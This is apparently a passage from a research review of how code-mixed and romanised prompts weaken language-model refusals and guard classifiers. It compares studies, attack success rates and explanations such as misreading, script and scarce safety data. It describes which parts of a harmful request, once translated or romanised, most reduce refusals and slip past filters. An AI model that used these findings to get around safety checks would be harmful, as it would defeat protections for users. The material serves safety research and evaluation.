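Unsafe answers generally rose where refusals fell. Mistral Small 4 gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of requests in English, 11.6% with a Spanish request part and 22.6% with a Spanish operation part. The figures for Gemini were 3.2%, 3.7% and 9.6%. This suggests that unsafe answers, and not only irrelevant ones, replaced at least some of the lost refusals.

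### How firm the difference is

Gemini's contrast between the two Spanish versions comes from only 14 requests. Of the 188 requests for which it gave usable answers to both versions, it refused 12 only when the request part was in Spanish and two only when the operation part was, a contrast of (12 − 2) / 188, or 5.3 points. It treated the other 174 alike, so they don't show which version is more likely to be refused. If the two versions were equally likely to be refused, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur with a probability of 0.013, the same as getting at least 12 heads or at least 12 tails in 14 coin tosses.

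That would normally count as significant, but the researchers had planned six tests, and each extra test made it more likely that one would look significant by chance. They used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest probability by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. The smallest probability, for the difference between DeepSeek's Spanish and Chinese contrasts, was significant at 0.002. The next smallest became 0.013 × 5 = 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. All three 5.3-point contrasts ended up at 0.065, so none was significant.

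The Spanish contrasts for Gemini and DeepSeek narrowly failed the six-test correction. Both passed when Qwen3.8-flash, an Alibaba model, judged the refusals. They also passed when the measure was unsafe compliance, even with the original judge. But the researchers had chosen refusal and the original judge in advance, so it would be wrong to switch to a more favourable count afterwards.

The evidence for Mistral's Spanish contrast is much stronger. Mistral refused 28 requests only when the request part was in Spanish and two only when the operation part was, and the difference remained significant after correction for 12 tests across all four models. The researchers added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the first results, so they call this part exploratory. A split of 28 to 2 is very hard to attribute to chance, but it comes from one model and one language.

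The averages over all nine versions give firmer results. Putting the operation part in Chinese lowered Gemini's refusals by 8.3 points, and putting it in Spanish lowered them by 6.7 points for Gemini and 6.3 for DeepSeek. All three effects remained statistically significant after correction for 46 tests. Translating the request part lowered refusals by only 1.1 to 2.3 points in these two models, and those effects were not statistically significant. However, the averages compare versions with different numbers of translated parts, so they don't separate the effect of which part is translated from the effect of how much is translated.

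The reversal contrast does not fully avoid that problem, because the operation part is usually longer. In Chinese it averaged 14.3 characters, compared with 6.1 for the request part, so a version with a Chinese operation part also contains more Chinese and less English. A model might refuse less often because there is less English in the prompt, as the comparison of GPT-4o's results across studies suggested. The researchers list this as a possible explanation and suggest comparing parts of equal length.

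They also asked Gemini to restate what each prompt requested. It restated both parts correctly for 70.4% of the prompts. Among requests where it restated both compared versions correctly, the contrast was 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, so misreading does not obviously explain the contrast.

It is less clear whether the effect has to do with harm. The researchers ran the same nine versions on 50 benign requests, and none of the contrasts was distinguishable from zero for any model. But the estimates ranged from −8.0 to +6.0 points, a range wide enough to include an effect like Gemini's. With 50 requests, a 5-point contrast amounts to two or three answers. The benign requests also came from a different collection and did not match the harmful ones in structure or length. The models might recognise harm better in English, or they might be more inclined to refuse any prompt that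 opens in another language.

### Ten languages with English insertions

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. They based their prompts on the Matrix Language Frame model, with another language supplying the grammar and about 60% of the text, and English supplying the rest. *Mujhe is window ko clean karne ka easy method batao* happens to have that ratio. The ten matrix languages were Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

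The prompts came from a collection of culturally sensitive questions. One set covered harms recognised across cultures, and a smaller set covered local harms, such as caste discrimination. Banerjee and colleagues tested three small open models and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was harmful. The average attack success rates across the ten languages were as follows.

| Model | General, English | General, mixed | Local, English | Local, mixed |
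|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4B | 9.19% | 67.58% | 36.63% | 68.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.84% | 49.08% | 74.79% | 84.08% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.24% | 72.07% | 74.16% | 84.66% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures, with Phi rising from 9.46% to 69.08% on the general questions. The English rates for these questions all correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 74 (5.41%, for example, is four), but most of the mixed rates don't (42.24% would be 31.26 responses). The English and mixed rates were therefore probably calculated from different numbers of responses.

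None of this could explain all of a rise of more than 50 points, and neither could errors by the judge, GPT-4o, unless most of them were in the same direction. Native speakers disagreed with GPT-4o's labels on 16.7% of the sampled responses in Hindi and 20.0% in Bengali.

It is less clear what caused the rise. Ceccatelli and colleagues also put English words into another language's grammar, but unsafe answers barely rose. One likely reason the results differ is that Banerjee and colleagues compared English answers to English questions with code-mixed answers to code-mixed questions. In Song and colleagues' test, asking for a mixed answer was enough on its own to make GPT-3.5 much less safe. Banerjee and colleagues also report no results for questions entirely in Hindi, Arabic and so on, so the models may have been just as unsafe in those languages without any mixing.

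Banerjee and colleagues observe that some of the largest changes were in languages distant from English, such as Arabic, Bengali and Japanese, but the pattern is weak. On the general questions, Phi's largest rise was in German, from 8.11% to 84.32%, and Llama's smallest was in Spanish, from 21.62% to 27.25%.

### Saliency drift

To find out why the mixed questions produced harmful answers, Banerjee and colleagues looked at which words had most influenced each response. They used integrated gradients, a method that gives every token an attribution score, which estimates how much that token contributed to the output. The method calculates the scores by adding up how the output responds as the input changes gradually from an uninformative baseline to the actual text.

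Raw scores are hard to compare between sentences, so they converted them to ranks. For a word w in an English question x, and its counterpart w′ in the mixed question x′:

RI(w; x) = 1 / (rank of w's attribution score in x)

ΔRI(w) = RI(w; x) − RI(w′; x′)

RI stands for "rank inverse", and the most influential word has an RI of 1. ΔRI is the saliency drift. A positive value means the word became less important after mixing.

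Their main example is a prejudiced question about immigrants and historical sites. The table gives the published scores for four words from the question, with ranks and drift calculated as if it contained only those words. *Nuksan* is Hindi for "damage".

| Word in the mix | Score in English | Score in the mix | Rank in English | Rank in the mix | ΔRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nuksan* | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
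| *immigrants* | 0.87 | 0.41 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 |
| *deface* | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3 | 4 | 1/3 − 1/4 = 0.08 |
| *sites* | 0.51 | 0.52 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 − 1 = −0.75 |

The score for *immigrants* fell by more than half, but its drift is zero because its rank did not change. The measure also gives most weight to changes near the top. A fall from first to second place counts for 0.5, while a fall from tenth to twentieth counts for 0.05.

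Across the whole test, words with harmful associations lost importance when the English question got a safe answer and the mixed one got a harmful answer. They lost little importance when both answers were safe or both were harmful. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the models stopped recognising these words as signs of harm, and that this led to the harmful answers.

The scores can't establish that, because an attribution score describes a word's influence on a particular output. In the cases with large drift, one output was a refusal or a deflection and the other was a harmful answer. The English word for "damage" may have more influence on a reply that objects to the question than on one that lists examples. The drift would then result from the model's compliance. This would also explain why drift was small where both replies were of the same kind, even though those questions were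 code-mixed too.

Another model component could affect both the scores and the answer. To show cause, researchers would have to change how strongly the model responds to a word while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the answer changed.

*Immigrants* and *deface* stayed in English in the mixed question, but their raw scores fell almost as much as that of *nuksan*. A failure to connect a Hindi word with its English meaning therefore cannot fully explain the change.

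### Replacing a few words at a time

Banerjee and colleagues also changed the questions themselves, which gives better evidence about causes. They took the English questions and translated only a few words into one of the ten languages, leaving the English grammar in place. To choose the words, they measured how much the toxicity score of a question fell when they removed each word:

δ(w) = S(x) − S(x without w)

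Banerjee and colleagues ranked the words in a question by δ, each word's contribution to the toxicity score S, which comes from a tool such as Perspective API. In one series of tests they translated the words with the highest δ, from one word up to six. In another they translated words between the 20th and 60th percentiles, which contribute little to the question's toxicity. They asked for a code-mixed answer each time. The published results are for Mistral-7B, but they report that the other models followed the same trend for the toxic words.

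| Question | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fully code-mixed, average | about 72% |
| English with milder words translated, average | 64–65% |
| Fully code-mixed, Spanish | 76% |
| English with the most toxic word in Spanish | 51% |
| English with the two most toxic words in Spanish | 39% |
| Fully code-mixed, Bengali | 64% |
| English with the most toxic word in Bengali | 28% |
| English with the two most toxic words in Bengali | 18% |

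Translating more than two toxic words made little further difference. Banerjee and colleagues infer that the context around the toxic words does more to prevent a harmful answer than the words themselves, and that the model fails to detect the intent when that context is in another language.

Translating a second toxic word into Bengali made the answers less harmful, which is hard to reconcile with their account of saliency drift. If models became unsafe because the toxic words lost their influence, translating more of those words should have made the answers more harmful.

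The inference about context is uncertain too, because the published comparison lacks a condition with fully English questions and code-mixed answers. If Mistral-7B gave harmful answers 65% of the time in that condition, translating the milder words had no effect, and translating the toxic ones made the model safer. If the rate was 20%, close to the rate for English questions with English answers, translating the milder words had a large effect.

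Translation can also soften a word. In one published example, *psychopaths* becomes the Bengali *pagol* ("mad"), which the model's answer explains as "mad or insane persons". A question about mad people is less hostile than one about psychopaths, so a milder answer is unsurprising. A judge might also be more likely to notice an insult if the answer repeats it in English rather than Bengali.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

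The component-translation study suggests that the language of the harmful content matters most, while the word-replacement experiment suggests that the language of its context does. Much of this conflict arises because the two studies divide the sentence differently.

In *Write a short guide that can help people scrub stubborn stains off windows*, the operation part runs from *help* to the end. If *stains* were the toxic word, *people*, *stubborn* and *windows* would be part of what Banerjee and colleagues call the context, but they are also in the operation part. Translating the operation part therefore changes both the toxic word and most of its context. The request part, *write a short guide*, contains neither the toxic word nor most of its context. The two findings are compatible if a model recognises harm from a whole phrase and has more trouble doing so when the phrase is in another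 language.

The experiments differ in other ways that could produce opposite results.

| | Component translation | Word replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount translated | A complete part of the request | A few words |
| Language of the answer | Left to the model | Code-mixed, as instructed |
| Requests | Mostly help with harmful acts | Culturally sensitive questions |
| Main outcome | Refusal | Harmful response |
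| Judge | Two models, plus a human check of 185 responses | GPT-4o, plus a human check in Hindi and Bengali |
| Models | Four commercial models | Mistral-7B |

The type of request may matter most. Replacing one insulting noun with a milder word can remove much of the harm from a prejudiced question, but a request for help with a crime can be just as dangerous without any toxic words. A toxicity score would therefore be a poor guide to which words make the requests in the component-translation study harmful.

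The component-translation study has better measurements than the word-replacement experiment. It compares the same requests with the same number of translated parts, lets the model choose its reply language, and uses a judge that matched the human verdict on refusal for 182 of the 185 responses. Its main weakness is that the parts differ in length. The word-replacement experiment has no English baseline, so even the direction of its effect is uncertain.

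### Scoring the first three predictions

Prediction 1 was that refusal depends on the language of the harmful words. If it depended on nothing else, a model would refuse as often when only the request part is translated as when both parts are in English, and as rarely when only the operation part is translated as when both parts are. This can be checked directly against the refusal rates according to Qwen3.8-flash, the study's other judge.

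| Model and language | Both parts English | Request part translated | Operation part translated | Both parts translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Spanish | 96.3% | 95.3% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Gemini, Chinese | 96.3% | 93.2% | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek, Spanish | 97.4% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 97.4% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Spanish | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
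| GPT-5.4-mini, Chinese | 99.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Mistral, Spanish | 88.9% | 88.4% | 76.3% | 77.9% |
| Mistral, Chinese | 88.9% | 81.6% | 79.5% | 75.8% |

The Spanish rows for Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral come close to the predicted pattern. GPT-5.4-mini refused almost everything in every language, so it could not show a difference, and DeepSeek was nearly as safe in Chinese as in English. Those results don't count against the prediction, because it applies only when a model refuses more reliably in English.

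Mistral's Chinese results do count against it. The assumption holds, since the model refused much less often with both parts in Chinese than with both in English. But putting only the instruction in Chinese produced more than half of that drop, even though the harmful content stayed in English. Unless the result is noise, which is possible with 190 requests, something other than the language of the harmful words must have mattered.

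The evidence partly supports Prediction 1, mainly in Spanish, and only in a looser form about the whole harmful phrase. It does not isolate the effect of content words, because the phrase's grammar changed with them. The word-replacement results count against the prediction, which implies that translating the most toxic words should be the most damaging change, but they are too ambiguous to outweigh the Spanish contrasts.

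Prediction 2 was that refusal follows the matrix language, and neither study tests it properly. Two results from Banerjee and colleagues fit the prediction. The models became much less safe when another language supplied the grammar and English supplied many of the content words. Partly translated questions, which kept English grammar, led to fewer harmful answers than these full mixes. But the other language also supplied most of the text in the full mixes, and far more than in the partly translated questions, so the amount of English could explain both results. The answers to the full mixes also changed language, which could have contributed to the first result.

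The component-translation study is weak evidence against Prediction 2. Translating the request part into Spanish puts Spanish grammar in the main clause, while translating the operation part leaves the main clause with English grammar. If the main clause's grammar determined whether models refused, they would have refused less often when the request part was in Spanish than when the operation part was, but they refused more often. However, models might rely on the grammar of the clause that contains the harm, which was still English in the version they refused more often.

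Prediction 3 was that models recognise harm more often in natural mixes that keep English technical words than in artificial mixes that translate them. Neither study compares the two. In the component-translation study, refusals dropped when the operation part, including its technical terms, was put in another language. That drop is in the predicted direction, but the versions that kept English technical terms were not natural mixes. On the study's five-point naturalness scale, 95% of the prompts in one single-language version scored at least 3, compared with only 44% in one mixed version.

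Banerjee and colleagues found that their fully mixed questions, which follow a realistic pattern, were more dangerous than English questions with a few words swapped. If natural mixing generally improved safety, the fully mixed questions should have been less dangerous. But the result is little evidence about technical terms, because the questions were about culture and the two kinds of mix had different grammar, so Prediction 3 remains untested.

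### Experiments that swap the matrix language

No published safety experiment appears to swap the matrix language while keeping the request and the balance of the two languages the same. Each study has usually tested only one direction. Zhou and colleagues put Chinese noun phrases into English grammar, and Banerjee and colleagues put English words into other grammars. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated only the words that distinguish a harmful request from its harmless counterpart and left the shared context in English.

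One reason may be that researchers want natural prompts. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activity reveals false answers. It uses Hindi grammar with English content words but never replaces Hindi function words, because doing so would produce text unlike anything bilingual people write.

Outside safety, researchers have tried both directions. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) found that putting English words into another language's grammar often improved comprehension, especially in models that were weak in that language. That comparison is with the other language alone. Compared with plain English, both kinds of mix usually do worse, as Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, found when they gave ten models factual questions in English, in one of nine other languages, and in mixes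 with either grammar. The average scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| English | 14.8 |
| Mixed, English grammar | 11.3 |
| Mixed, other language's grammar | 8.7 |
| Other language | 6.7 |

Swapping the grammar made a difference of 2.6 points. The mixed questions came from *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, which had found a gap of only about half a point with a different set of models and languages.

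Park and colleagues also examined the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. They averaged these over a question and measured whether the mixed version was more similar to the English version or to the other-language version:

anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other-language version

The average was +0.246 with English grammar and −0.320 with the other language's grammar, so the internal representation moved towards the language that supplied the grammar. This resembles the premise of Prediction 2, that the matrix language shapes how a model encodes the whole request.

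But the mixes with English grammar also contained more English, about 59% of the tokens compared with 40% in the other mixes. When Park and colleagues kept only questions with 45% to 55% English, the separation between the two kinds of mix fell by roughly 70%, from 1.30 to 0.38 in one model and from 1.74 to 0.55 in another, but remained clearly above zero.

They then changed only the word order, mixing English and Korean and scoring each question on a scale where plain English is 1 and plain Korean is −1. English words in Korean order averaged 0.647 across three models, and Korean words in English order averaged −0.876. The language of the words therefore determined whether the average was positive or negative, and word order moved it only part of the way towards zero. Function words and endings may account for more of the effect of grammar than word order does. Part of the effect of grammar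 may also be an artefact of averaging, since a mix with Korean grammar shares its particles and verb endings with the all-Korean question, and that alone would make the two look similar.

None of these questions was harmful, and a model could represent a request as more Korean without becoming less likely to refuse it. The difference in scores is a more immediate problem for a safety experiment, because swapping the matrix language could change how well models understand a request as well as whether they recognise the harm.

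## Misreading, script and scarce training data as other explanations

A mixed request could get an unsafe answer for reasons unrelated to which language supplies its grammar. The model may misread the request, or the spelling may be unfamiliar. It may also have been trained on too little text, or too few safety examples, in one of the languages. Any of these could make a model treat the two window sentences differently.

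### Which kind of mix models read better

*Lost in the Mix* compared two kinds of mixed text in eight open models: English sentences with nouns in Arabic, German, French or Chinese, and sentences in one of those languages with English nouns. The questions tested reading comprehension, general knowledge and the ability to tell whether one sentence follows from another.

Putting foreign nouns into English questions lowered every model's score, while putting English nouns into questions in other languages usually raised scores. For example, Mistral-7B's accuracy on Arabic questions rose from 35% to 48%. The two comparisons start from different baselines, so this contrast alone doesn't show that the direction of mixing has a strong effect. Averaging the eight models' published scores for each version allows a direct comparison.

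| Other language | All English | English with the other language's nouns | Other language with English nouns | All in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 60.5% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 46.5% |
| German | 60.5% | 54.9% | 53.1% | 51.1% |
| French | 60.5% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| Chinese | 60.5% | 55.6% | 54.9% | 51.9% |

Putting Arabic nouns into English questions lowers scores by about seven points, and putting English nouns into Arabic questions raises them by about six, so both mixes end up at about 53%. The two mixes never differ by more than two points. Most of the apparent asymmetry comes from how well the models did in each language before any mixing. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* also reports only a small advantage for English grammar, as do Park and colleagues.

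Compared with all-Arabic questions, putting only the nouns in English raised scores almost as much as putting everything except the nouns in English. This is surprising because the second mix contains much more English. It fits the idea behind Prediction 1, that content words account for much of the effect, although the result concerns understanding, not refusal.

Neither study supports Prediction 5, that models respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical switches. In *Lost in the Mix*, replacing a random fifth of the words harmed performance about as much as replacing nouns according to linguistic rules. In the study of 16 mixed varieties, the average score was 14.5 for questions with random switches and 14.6 for those with natural-sounding ones.

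Some of the lost accuracy may have causes other than misunderstanding. In *Lost in the Mix*, telling Qwen 72B that a question mixed English with another language raised its scores to between 70% and 72%, slightly above its 69% on plain English. The same instruction lowered Llama 70B's score on English with Arabic nouns from 66% to 53%. A model's performance on the same mixed text can therefore change a great deal with the instruction it is given.

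If misreading caused the unsafe answers, the kind of mix that models read worse should also be the less safe one, but the safety experiments don't show this. Compared with plain English, models lose roughly four to eight points of accuracy both on English sentences with foreign words and on other languages' sentences with English words. Yet Zhou and colleagues found almost no change in safety for four of five models with Chinese nouns in English sentences, while Banerjee and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe answers rose by more than 50 points in some models with English words in other languages' sentences. The studies used different models and requests, but a similar loss of comprehension is unlikely to explain such different results.

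### How confusion can pass for safety

A model that misreads a harmful request may produce something useless, and many benchmarks would count that as a safe response. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a volunteer project that ran into this problem with Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model. The team used recent news to write harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian, and had native and near-native speakers check them. They then used a language model to sort the responses.

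After reading many responses, the team added a "confused" category for answers in the wrong language, answers that treated the prompt as a translation exercise, and incoherent text. About 30% of the responses were confused and 66% were genuine refusals. With only two labels, harmful and not harmful, both groups would have counted as not harmful, and the model would have appeared 96% safe.

The remaining 4% were harmful, but that figure understates the risk if the model later learns to read such prompts. If it understood all of them and complied as often as it did with the ones it already understood, the unsafe rate would be 4 out of 70, or about 6%. If it complied with every prompt that had confused it, the rate would be 34%. The team says it cannot predict how the model would respond to those prompts once it understood them.

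A confused answer can also make a model look unsafe, as happened with the keyword matching that Nguyen and colleagues tested. The same answer can therefore raise one team's safety score and lower another's.

The Cohere Labs figures are preliminary. Seven volunteers with little computing power produced them, and they don't report the number of prompts or a margin of error. They also give no results for unmixed prompts, so plain Hindi or Romanian might have confused the model just as much. The team suggests that mixed prompts fall outside the range in which the model's safety training works reliably, but says this hypothesis needs more testing.

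*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence that misreading can look like safety. The researchers collected 10,245 prompts in Bangla (Bengali) and prepared each in three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and a mix in which software replaced about 40% of the Bangla words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. Six chat models answered the harmful prompts in a test set, and other models judged how often the six complied.

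| Models | Complied, Bangla script | Complied, code-mixed | Complied, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 35.8% | 36.6% | 34.0% |
| Command A+ and TigerLLM | 35.9% | 35.2% | 19.9% |
| The other four | 35.8% | 37.3% | 41.1% |

Command A+ and TigerLLM became much less likely to comply when requests were romanised, while the other four models became more likely to. These changes offset each other in the average for all six, so romanised spelling seems to make no difference overall, or even to help slightly.

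Kabir and colleagues conclude that Command A+ and TigerLLM were failing to understand the romanised text, so the models probably hadn't become better at recognising harm. The test also included insulting or provocative prompts that asked for no harmful help and should have received a useful answer. Command A+ handled 71.0% of these appropriately in Bangla script but 25.2% in Latin letters, and TigerLLM's share fell from 75.8% to 32.8%.

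The same caution applies to results in the opposite direction. On IndicJR, a benchmark for South Asian languages cited by Kabir and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded less often with romanised or mixed prompts. The models may have recognised harm better, or they may have misread the prompts.

### Script and spelling

*BanglaShield* separates the effect of spelling from that of mixing better than most studies because it keeps the request the same while changing its written form. The six chat models and three guard classifiers labelled the prompts, and the table gives the share of unsafe prompts they labelled safe.

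| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chat models, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

Mixing raised the miss rate by only two or three points, whereas romanisation raised the chat models' average by 16 points and roughly doubled the rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer unsafe prompts after romanisation, but it also flagged 19.8% of safe prompts, up from 1.0%, so it seems to have become more likely to flag any prompt.

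The language of the inserted words made little difference. The chat models' average score for rating severity correctly fell by 2.6 points with English insertions, 2.2 with Hindi and 1.8 with Urdu. If English content words helped models recognise harm, as Prediction 1 suggests, English insertions should have raised the score or at least lowered it less than the others did.

This is only moderate evidence against the prediction. Software randomly chose which words to replace, so it often left the harmful word in Bangla and sometimes replaced function words, which produced ungrammatical sentences. Kabir and colleagues also did not test the prompts in English, so they could not check the prediction's assumption that models recognise harm more reliably in English.

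Romanised spelling may weaken safety behaviour partly by making text harder for models to understand. Romanised Bangla has no standard spelling, and it merges some sounds that the Bangla script distinguishes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) found that models translated Urdu idioms better from Urdu script than from Latin letters, and attributed the difference to inconsistent romanised spelling.

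But the study of 16 mixed varieties found no clear effect of script on understanding. It tested models on mixed questions in Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, written in both native and Roman script. On average, romanisation lowered scores by about one point in Marathi and raised them slightly in Urdu. Individual models varied more: the score of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 19.2 to 11.7 on Marathi, while that of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 16.7 to 17.6. A language model romanised the questions and probably spelled words more consistently than people do, so the results may understate the difficulty of real messages.

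Studies that compare a post with its English translation provide less evidence about script. In *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026), five models labelled posts in Urdu script as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated the posts into English and labelled them again. The label changed for 15.9% to 31.6% of posts, depending on the model. Between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts were labelled normal in Urdu but not in English.

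Kara-Isitt and colleagues attribute these misses to the script rather than to poor comprehension. Their comparison can't establish that, because translation changes the language as well as the script. How a post is translated also affects its label. In a check on 125 posts translated by two other systems, a model gave both translations the same label only 77% to 86% of the time.

The comparison of guard classifiers in *Going PLACES* also relies on translation. Mixing changed labels in both directions, so its net effect was small. ShieldGemma labelled 2.13% of image prompts unsafe in English but safe when mixed, and these made up 39% of all the prompts it flagged in English. Another 1.57% changed from safe to unsafe, so mixing reduced the share it flagged by about half a percentage point. For Perspective API, the toxicity scorer, the figures were 5.27% and 4.97%, a net difference of 0.3 points.

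One of the prompts that changed in the opposite direction asked for a picture of a man holding *igiya*, the Hausa word for "rope". A classifier labelled it unsafe, but not the version with the English word. It may not have recognised the Hausa word. These guards seem more unstable than consistently too lenient on mixed prompts. Script is unlikely to be the main cause, since the published examples are all in Latin letters.

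### Too little text or too few safety examples

People often attribute models' weaker safety in some languages to scarce training data, which could mean scarce pretraining data or scarce safety-training data. If pretraining included little Swahili, a model may misread a harmful Swahili request. If pretraining included plenty of Swahili but safety training included few Swahili examples, the model may interpret the request correctly and still not refuse it. The two problems often occur together, but they should produce different evidence.

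| Evidence | If pretraining text is scarce | If safety training is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmless questions | Poor | Good |
| Effect of adding ordinary text in the language | More refusals | Little change |
| Effect of adding safety examples in the language | Limited | More refusals |
| Where refusals are missing | In most kinds of harmful request | Mainly in kinds that the safety examples leave out |

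Most published evidence cannot separate a shortage of safety training examples from a model's poor grasp of the language. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier work in which safety training reduced harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of data but only 20% in low-resource languages. Developers may have included too few examples in the low-resource languages, or the model may know those languages too poorly for more examples to help much.

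In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked inside three models for signs that they recognised harm. They grouped 23 languages by their share of a large web collection, which is a rough guide to how much pretraining text each had. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the best-resourced languages and 43.9% in the least-resourced, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

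The researchers then measured how the models' internal activity differed between harmful and harmless requests in the well-resourced languages, and used that difference to score requests in the other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The models had evidently learned enough of these languages to distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, even when they didn't refuse.

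That rules out a complete failure to understand the language as a general explanation, but not a partial one. Harmful requests in the least-resourced languages tended to score lower, which could happen if the models only partly understood them. A model might also detect that a request is about a dangerous subject without working out exactly what the user wants.

Kabir and colleagues trained their own guard classifier from the same pretrained model each time, changing only the safety examples. The version trained only on Bangla script scored 87.2 out of 100 on prompts in that script, 76.3 on mixed prompts and 39.4 on romanised ones. The version trained on all three forms scored 84.4 on romanised prompts. Because the pretraining was the same, the low score must have come mainly from a lack of labelled romanised examples.

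The experiment tested a small classifier, not a chat model, and the classifier's pretraining had already included romanised text. The scores are also inflated, because most of the safe prompts were customer complaints about products, which are easy to distinguish from harmful requests. Still, the result shows that a model with enough pretraining to handle a written form can fail on it because it lacks safety examples in that form.

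Researchers could also look for gaps in the safety data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined 20 public datasets that covered Hausa, Swahili or French. It found nothing written by native speakers on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili, although both languages had data on hate speech. If scarce safety training is the problem, switching from English to Swahili should weaken a model's refusals more for requests about self-harm than for those about hate speech. If the model knows too little Swahili, refusals should weaken on both topics. The audit did not test any models, and developers may have private data that fills these gaps.

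In a 2026 experiment by Marx and Dunaiski, cited by Onuoha and colleagues, newer models mostly resisted single harmful requests translated into low-resource languages, but gave harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time when the attack took place over several messages. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that developers fixed the weakness easiest to test. The result favours scarce safety training over misreading as an explanation, since a model that can refuse a single Swahili request must understand some Swahili. But long conversations can weaken refusal in English too, so the figures need an English comparison.

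The quality of safety examples matters as well as their number. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes research in which naively translated training data made performance worse. Translation quality can also vary within a single project. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project that used the same process for Hausa and Swahili. The Swahili translations easily met the project's quality standard, but a set of Hausa translations did not.

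Scarce pretraining data may matter less for ordinary code-mixing than for full translation, because much of the sentence is in English. In the study of 16 mixed varieties, models averaged 16.9 on plain English questions, 15.3 on Spanish–English ones and 13.5 on questions that mixed English with Toba Batak, a regional language of Indonesia. The loss for Toba Batak was about twice as large as for Spanish, but some of it may be due to faulty questions, since native speakers rated the Toba Batak versions below 3 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning.

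### What each explanation predicts when the languages exchange roles

The reversal contrast can help distinguish these explanations from Predictions 1 and 2. For Hindi and English, it is positive when a model refuses prompts with English content words in Hindi grammar more often than prompts with Hindi content words in English grammar.

If misreading were the cause, the contrast between the two kinds of mix should be small, because models understand both about equally well. It might be slightly negative, since some studies found that models do a little better with English grammar. The contrast should disappear among requests that the model understands in both versions, but Gemini's did not in the component-translation study. Ceccatelli and colleagues also argue that misreading doesn't easily explain why models give harmful answers that are useful.

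If spelling is the problem, the result should depend on how the Hindi is written. Romanised function words such as *ko* and *ka* are short and very common, so a model has probably seen their usual spellings more often than those of an uncommon noun. When the Hindi is in Latin letters, the version with Hindi content words should therefore get fewer refusals, giving the same positive contrast as Prediction 1. Writing the Hindi words in Devanagari should shrink that contrast.

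Spelling cannot explain the Spanish results in the component-translation study, because Spanish has a standard spelling and uses the Latin alphabet. DeepSeek showed a larger contrast in Spanish than in Chinese. Spelling also cannot directly explain why mixed speech without English drew more unsafe answers in the experiment by Ceccatelli and colleagues, since the models received those requests as audio.

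Scarce pretraining predicts a positive contrast too. A language has few function words, and they appear often even in a small amount of text, but many of its technical nouns may hardly appear at all. The model should handle sentences that depend on those nouns worst, and it should also give poor answers to harmless questions that use equally rare words. This explanation fits rare languages better than Spanish or German, which have some of the most text. Yet Mistral refused much less often when the harmful content was in Spanish, and Banerjee and colleagues found Phi's largest increase in harmful answers in German.

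Scarce safety training data can explain why a model refuses more reliably in English than in Hindi, which Predictions 1 and 2 both assume, but not which part of a mixed sentence the model relies on. On its own, it therefore gives no reason to expect the contrast to go in a particular direction. In the simplest form of this explanation, refusal depends only on how much of the request is in English, so the contrast should be zero whenever both versions contain equal amounts of English.

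The component-translation results do not fit that simple form well. Once the harmful content was in Spanish, also translating the instruction left even less English in the request, but refusals barely changed. The amount of English may still matter, but its effect seems to depend on where the English appears in the request.

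## How a model can register harm and still comply

Aziz and colleagues could often tell harmful requests from harmless ones by a model's internal activity, even in languages where the model seldom refused. Harm and refusal correspond to different patterns in that activity, and the harm pattern doesn't always produce the refusal pattern. A model might therefore also register the harm in a code-mixed request and still give an unsafe answer.

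### Harm and refusal as separate directions

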